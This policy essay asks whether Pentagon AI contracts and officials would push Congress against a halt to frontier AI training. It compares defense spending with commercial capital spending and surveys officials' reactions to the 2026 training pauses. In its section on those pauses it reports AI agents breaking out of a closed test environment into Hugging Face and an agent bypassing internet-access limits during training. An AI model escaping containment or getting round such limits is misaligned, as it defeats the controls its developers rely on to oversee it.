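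Targeting doesn't always require the newest model either. A 2024 case study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using AI to target artillery, was as efficient as the best unit in recent American history. The corps probably did this without a frontier model, since Claude reached secure government systems only at the end of 2024.

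Outside analysts often say the military's main problem is using the AI it already has. *Honchoing AI in the Air Force* (Sweeney, 2025), a CSET policy brief, recommends that the Air Force use AI widely for simple, tedious tasks. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* argues that adoption will decide whether the American or the Chinese military wins the AI race, and that many promising Pentagon pilot projects never spread. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink seems to share this priority. In his foreword to the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, he tells leaders to concentrate on getting AI "into the hands of operators".

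If these people are right, a halt might not hurt the military much for several years. It could even help adoption, because instructors and engineers would no longer have to deal with a new model every few months.

Testing gives an office a practical reason to want a model that doesn't change. Suppose an office needs four months to test a model for planning convoys, but Larkfield releases a new version every three months, so the office is always behind. It can skip versions, test less, or ask Larkfield to keep one version unchanged for two years. A careful program manager would often choose the last option, although the 30-day rule discourages it.

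The Pentagon has also become less able to test the AI models it uses. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (War on the Rocks, 2026), Kane and Chaudhry accept that AI is now central to how the United States fights, since commanders used Claude through Maven in the Iran war. But they report that Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent testing office roughly in half in May 2025. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list and has not adapted its methods to general-purpose models. Officers who rely on each new model therefore bear some of a risk that nobody has properly measured.

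Michael feared that if an operator violated the terms of Anthropic's contract, the model could "just stop in the middle of an operation", as iTnews' *AI contract restrictions could threaten military missions, US official says* reported. Judge Lin later found that Anthropic could not shut down a model the military had installed, but the fear still shows that a commander would rather have a slightly worse model that keeps working than a better one that might stop.

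The size of frontier models matters even less to the drone programs. According to ExecutiveGov's *Troy Meink on Air Force's Crewed-Uncrewed Force Design*, the Air Force wants at least 500 uncrewed aircraft by 2032 to take over missions from manned fighters, and 500 of another type at a fraction of their cost. Meink had said in April that a system that works perfectly is "a failed program" if it costs too much to buy enough of them (ExecutiveGov's *Troy Meink Offers Update on Air Force's Acquisition Reform*). Small models suit such aircraft, as they suit other cheap drones. Frontier models might help engineers design the aircraft or train the small models, but current models can already do some of that.

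Newer models have often been more reliable as well as more capable, which complicates the argument from reliability, because Bradley may need a better model before he can have the confidence he wants. If reliability comes mainly from scaling, a demand for reliable AI is also a demand for scaling. The military could keep improving reliability during a halt if it comes mainly from testing, good data and software that checks the model's work. Both probably contribute, in proportions that vary by task. Errors seem easier to fix with checks when a model turns a top-secret report into a secret one than when it plans a campaign.

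Using or selling military AI probably doesn't give most people an interest in building larger models. The case for such an interest is stronger in a few fields that leaders care about a lot, mainly cyber operations, intelligence and ambitious AI agent projects. A few senior officials in those fields could matter more than two million employees with chatbots. But they are a much smaller group than people suggest when they describe the whole military AI budget as a lobby for larger models.

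### Defense money beside commercial money

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, up 77 percent from $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Capital spending pays for lasting assets, which here are mostly data centers and their equipment.

The four frontier AI awards of 2025 had a combined ceiling of $800 million, which the four technology firms would spend in about ten hours at the planned rate. They would spend the $2.0 million that the Pentagon had obligated to OpenAI by March 2026 in less than a minute and a half.

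| Defense money | Amount | Share of $725 billion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's known obligations under its 2025 award | $2.0 million | 0.0003% |
| Combined ceiling of the four 2025 awards | $800 million | 0.1% |
| Pentagon money earmarked for nine AI firms in a year | $5.8 billion | 0.8% |
| AI Arsenal, requested but not enacted | $29.5 billion | 4% |

The comparison is rough because only some of the money goes toward training. The technology firms also buy computers to run models, store customers' files and serve advertisements, and Amazon builds warehouses. If a tenth of the money, or $72.5 billion, went toward training, the full $800 million would equal about 1 percent of that, still too little to decide whether anyone trains another model. Fortune (2026) wrote during the dispute with the Pentagon that Anthropic "can afford to lose a defense contract".

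The AI Arsenal would involve a more substantial sum if Congress funded it. Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defense spending subcommittee, has said that Congress is "out of time" for the reconciliation bill that was supposed to pay for it, according to Defense Daily's *Meink to Receive Recommendations on Mass Production Early Next Year*.

The Pentagon's strategy depends on commercial money. Hegseth wrote that the department would take advantage of the "hundreds of billions" that private investors are putting into American AI. Michael listed "capital formation" among the areas where the United States has to stay ahead, along with chips, power and innovation. So the Pentagon gets most of the benefit of new models without paying to train them, and it would lose that benefit if investors stopped paying. Senior officials therefore have a much larger interest in private scaling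 than their own budget for it would suggest.

Investors don't currently need the help. If the AI market collapsed, however, the Pentagon might become important as a customer of last resort. Officials who had planned around steadily better models would then have a reason to ask Congress for money to keep a developer or its data centers running, which would be Kurth's bail-out imperative. $29.5 billion would also look much larger if commercial customers were cancelling orders. Nothing like this has happened yet, and Congress might let the developer fail.

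For now, defense mostly gives opponents of a halt another argument. A chipmaker sounds self-interested if it opposes a halt because it would lose sales, but it can quote an Air Force secretary who sounds responsible when he says the country must not lose the race. A general can also now tell Congress about actual operations in which a frontier model helped, which he could not do before developers permitted military use. After the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro and the first days of the Iran war, the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told Axios that using AI in both added to the American military's advantage in experience.

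The Nation (2026), which is critical of the Pentagon's plans, says officials present the rush to adopt AI as "absolutely necessary" for keeping ahead of China. This claim can serve people with money at stake whether or not it is true. But anyone who fears China can make it, so it doesn't depend on defense contracts.

In May 2023, the Pentagon's chief information officer, John Sherman, answered "No" to calls for a six-month pause in AI development, which he described as "taking a knee for six months" (Demarest (2023), in *Pentagon won’t pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says*). OpenAI's policy still banned military use, and the Pentagon's awards to frontier developers were two years away. The contracts therefore can't have caused his opposition, though they may have made the same position easier to defend later.

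### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed test environment and into Hugging Face, an online library where developers share models and data. Companies that had talked for years about slowing down then paused or delayed some of their training. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that for two weeks it had stopped part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes. It also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until August 28. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

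OpenAI had to stop again in September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access during training. It then paused other training and testing of its most capable models with software tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved a public model release planned for October, Reuters reported.

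Some people in the industry also asked for slower development generally, though none of this was a binding halt. Employees of frontier developers signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which developers improve their models' capabilities. OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk supported him, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*.

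Their support does not fit well with the theory that defense contracts lead companies to defend scaling. OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, both had agreements for classified networks. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google's AI laboratory, also joined the call, and Google had such an agreement too. The contracts did not stop these men from supporting a slowdown, though their reasons may have been selfish. A slowdown that applied to everyone would protect the leading companies from having to outspend one another.

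Nvidia's chief executive objected to slowing AI development. "Run as fast as you can," he said at a conference in San Francisco, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026), which relays a report in the Guardian. Nvidia also has a classified agreement with the Pentagon, but it makes most of its money by selling chips for commercial data centers and would have had the same reason to object without the agreement.

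Defense officials also objected to a slowdown. On September 23 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". He heads the CDAO, the office that awarded the frontier contracts, so he has an interest in protecting its programs. In the same appearance he called GenAI.mil "a huge win" and said the Pentagon wanted to harness the commercial dominance of American developers. However, he cited competition with China as his reason for rejecting a slowdown. His objection to "unilateral" disarmament also doesn't show whether he would oppose a halt that bound both countries.

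Meink similarly said that staying ahead in AI is probably one of the country's most important tasks, for military and economic reasons, according to Népszava's *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt*, a Hungarian article that relays Politico's reporting. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, replied that an AI system that escapes control could harm the Pentagon as it could any other organization. He said the department was good at assessing risks but had so far avoided responsibility for this one.

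Michael came closest to supporting some restraint. In June he endorsed letting the government spend up to 30 days before release examining a model that could be used as a weapon, to find and fix the weaknesses it might expose in power grids or hospitals. He said OpenAI, Google and even Anthropic thought this was a good idea. The delay is voluntary and doesn't stop training. Later, as a member of President Trump's "super intelligence" task force, he threatened AI companies with export controls if they didn't cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Michael seems more interested in controlling contractors than in protecting them, which is the bureau's role in Adams's iron triangle.

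Program offices, Palantir, drone makers and the older weapons contractors do not appear to have publicly supported or opposed any of the training pauses, the "Pacing the Frontier" letter or the companies' call for a slower pace. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, has complained that regulation and bureaucracy weakened the West against China, as the Brennan Center notes, but he was talking about how the military buys and adopts technology.

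This silence is weak evidence. Program managers rarely comment on national policy, and outsiders would not know if any had complained privately. The pauses were also short, and there is no sign that the military lost a model it was already using. People interested only in using AI would therefore have had no reason to object, and even someone who needed the next model could easily have waited a few weeks for it.

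Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that large technology companies were pitching ideas in August to keep federal contracts coming, while the White House was working with developers on safety measures. The pitches show that the companies valued these contracts.

The President's position was the clearest, and there is little reason to think that a program office had to persuade him of it. In May he called off the signing of an executive order on AI because he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. In September he rejected the industry's concerns, called opposition to AI and data centers a "SICK conspiracy", and argued that China would benefit from American restrictions. He also wrote of AI that "we will cherish it, help it, and watch over it, as it grows" (Graham (2026), in *Trump floats ‘AI Force’ to boost industry*).

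Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development the same day Stanley spoke. A vote on it would test defense interests better than the pauses did, because a law could prevent the next model from being developed. Program managers would still have to follow the administration's position in public, but their contractors could lobby as they liked.

### Whether defense interests would decide the outcome

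A skeptic can accept that a few military offices need scaling and still think that other forces will decide whether there is a halt, and that the defense constituency will merely join whichever side was already going to win. Given $725 billion a year in planned spending, a president who dislikes restrictions and a widespread fear of China, Congress would probably reject a halt even if the Pentagon had never bought a model. If a disaster frightened enough voters, Congress might pass one within weeks, even if some military officers objected. The break-in at Hugging Face slowed developers more in a few weeks than years of argument had.

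This objection is probably right about an ordinary vote in Congress in 2026, but some decisions are close. The House voted to cut the B-1 bomber's funding by a margin of three votes. If a halt took the form of a treaty, just over a third of senators could block it. A few senators who trusted a cyber commander's judgment could then decide the outcome, even if the commander had no money at stake and believed that his unit needed a better model.

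Defense interests could also affect what kind of halt Congress passed. Frightened legislators might agree to stop training but accept an exemption for the military, since few would want to vote against the armed forces. The exemption would create new contractors and military offices that depended on training. They would still depend on it when the fear had faded and the law came up for renewal, and some of their staff would know more about the subject than anyone in Congress.

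The reply depends on a close vote or a badly drafted law, and neither is certain. It also requires defenders who need larger models, and so far there seem to be few. That could change if Congress paid for government data centers to train models, or if more military work became a contest in which an older model quickly loses its value. Cyber operations are already close to this. If the same happened in air defense or electronic warfare, many more officers would have a reason to want the next model, even if the company that trained it had never lobbied them.
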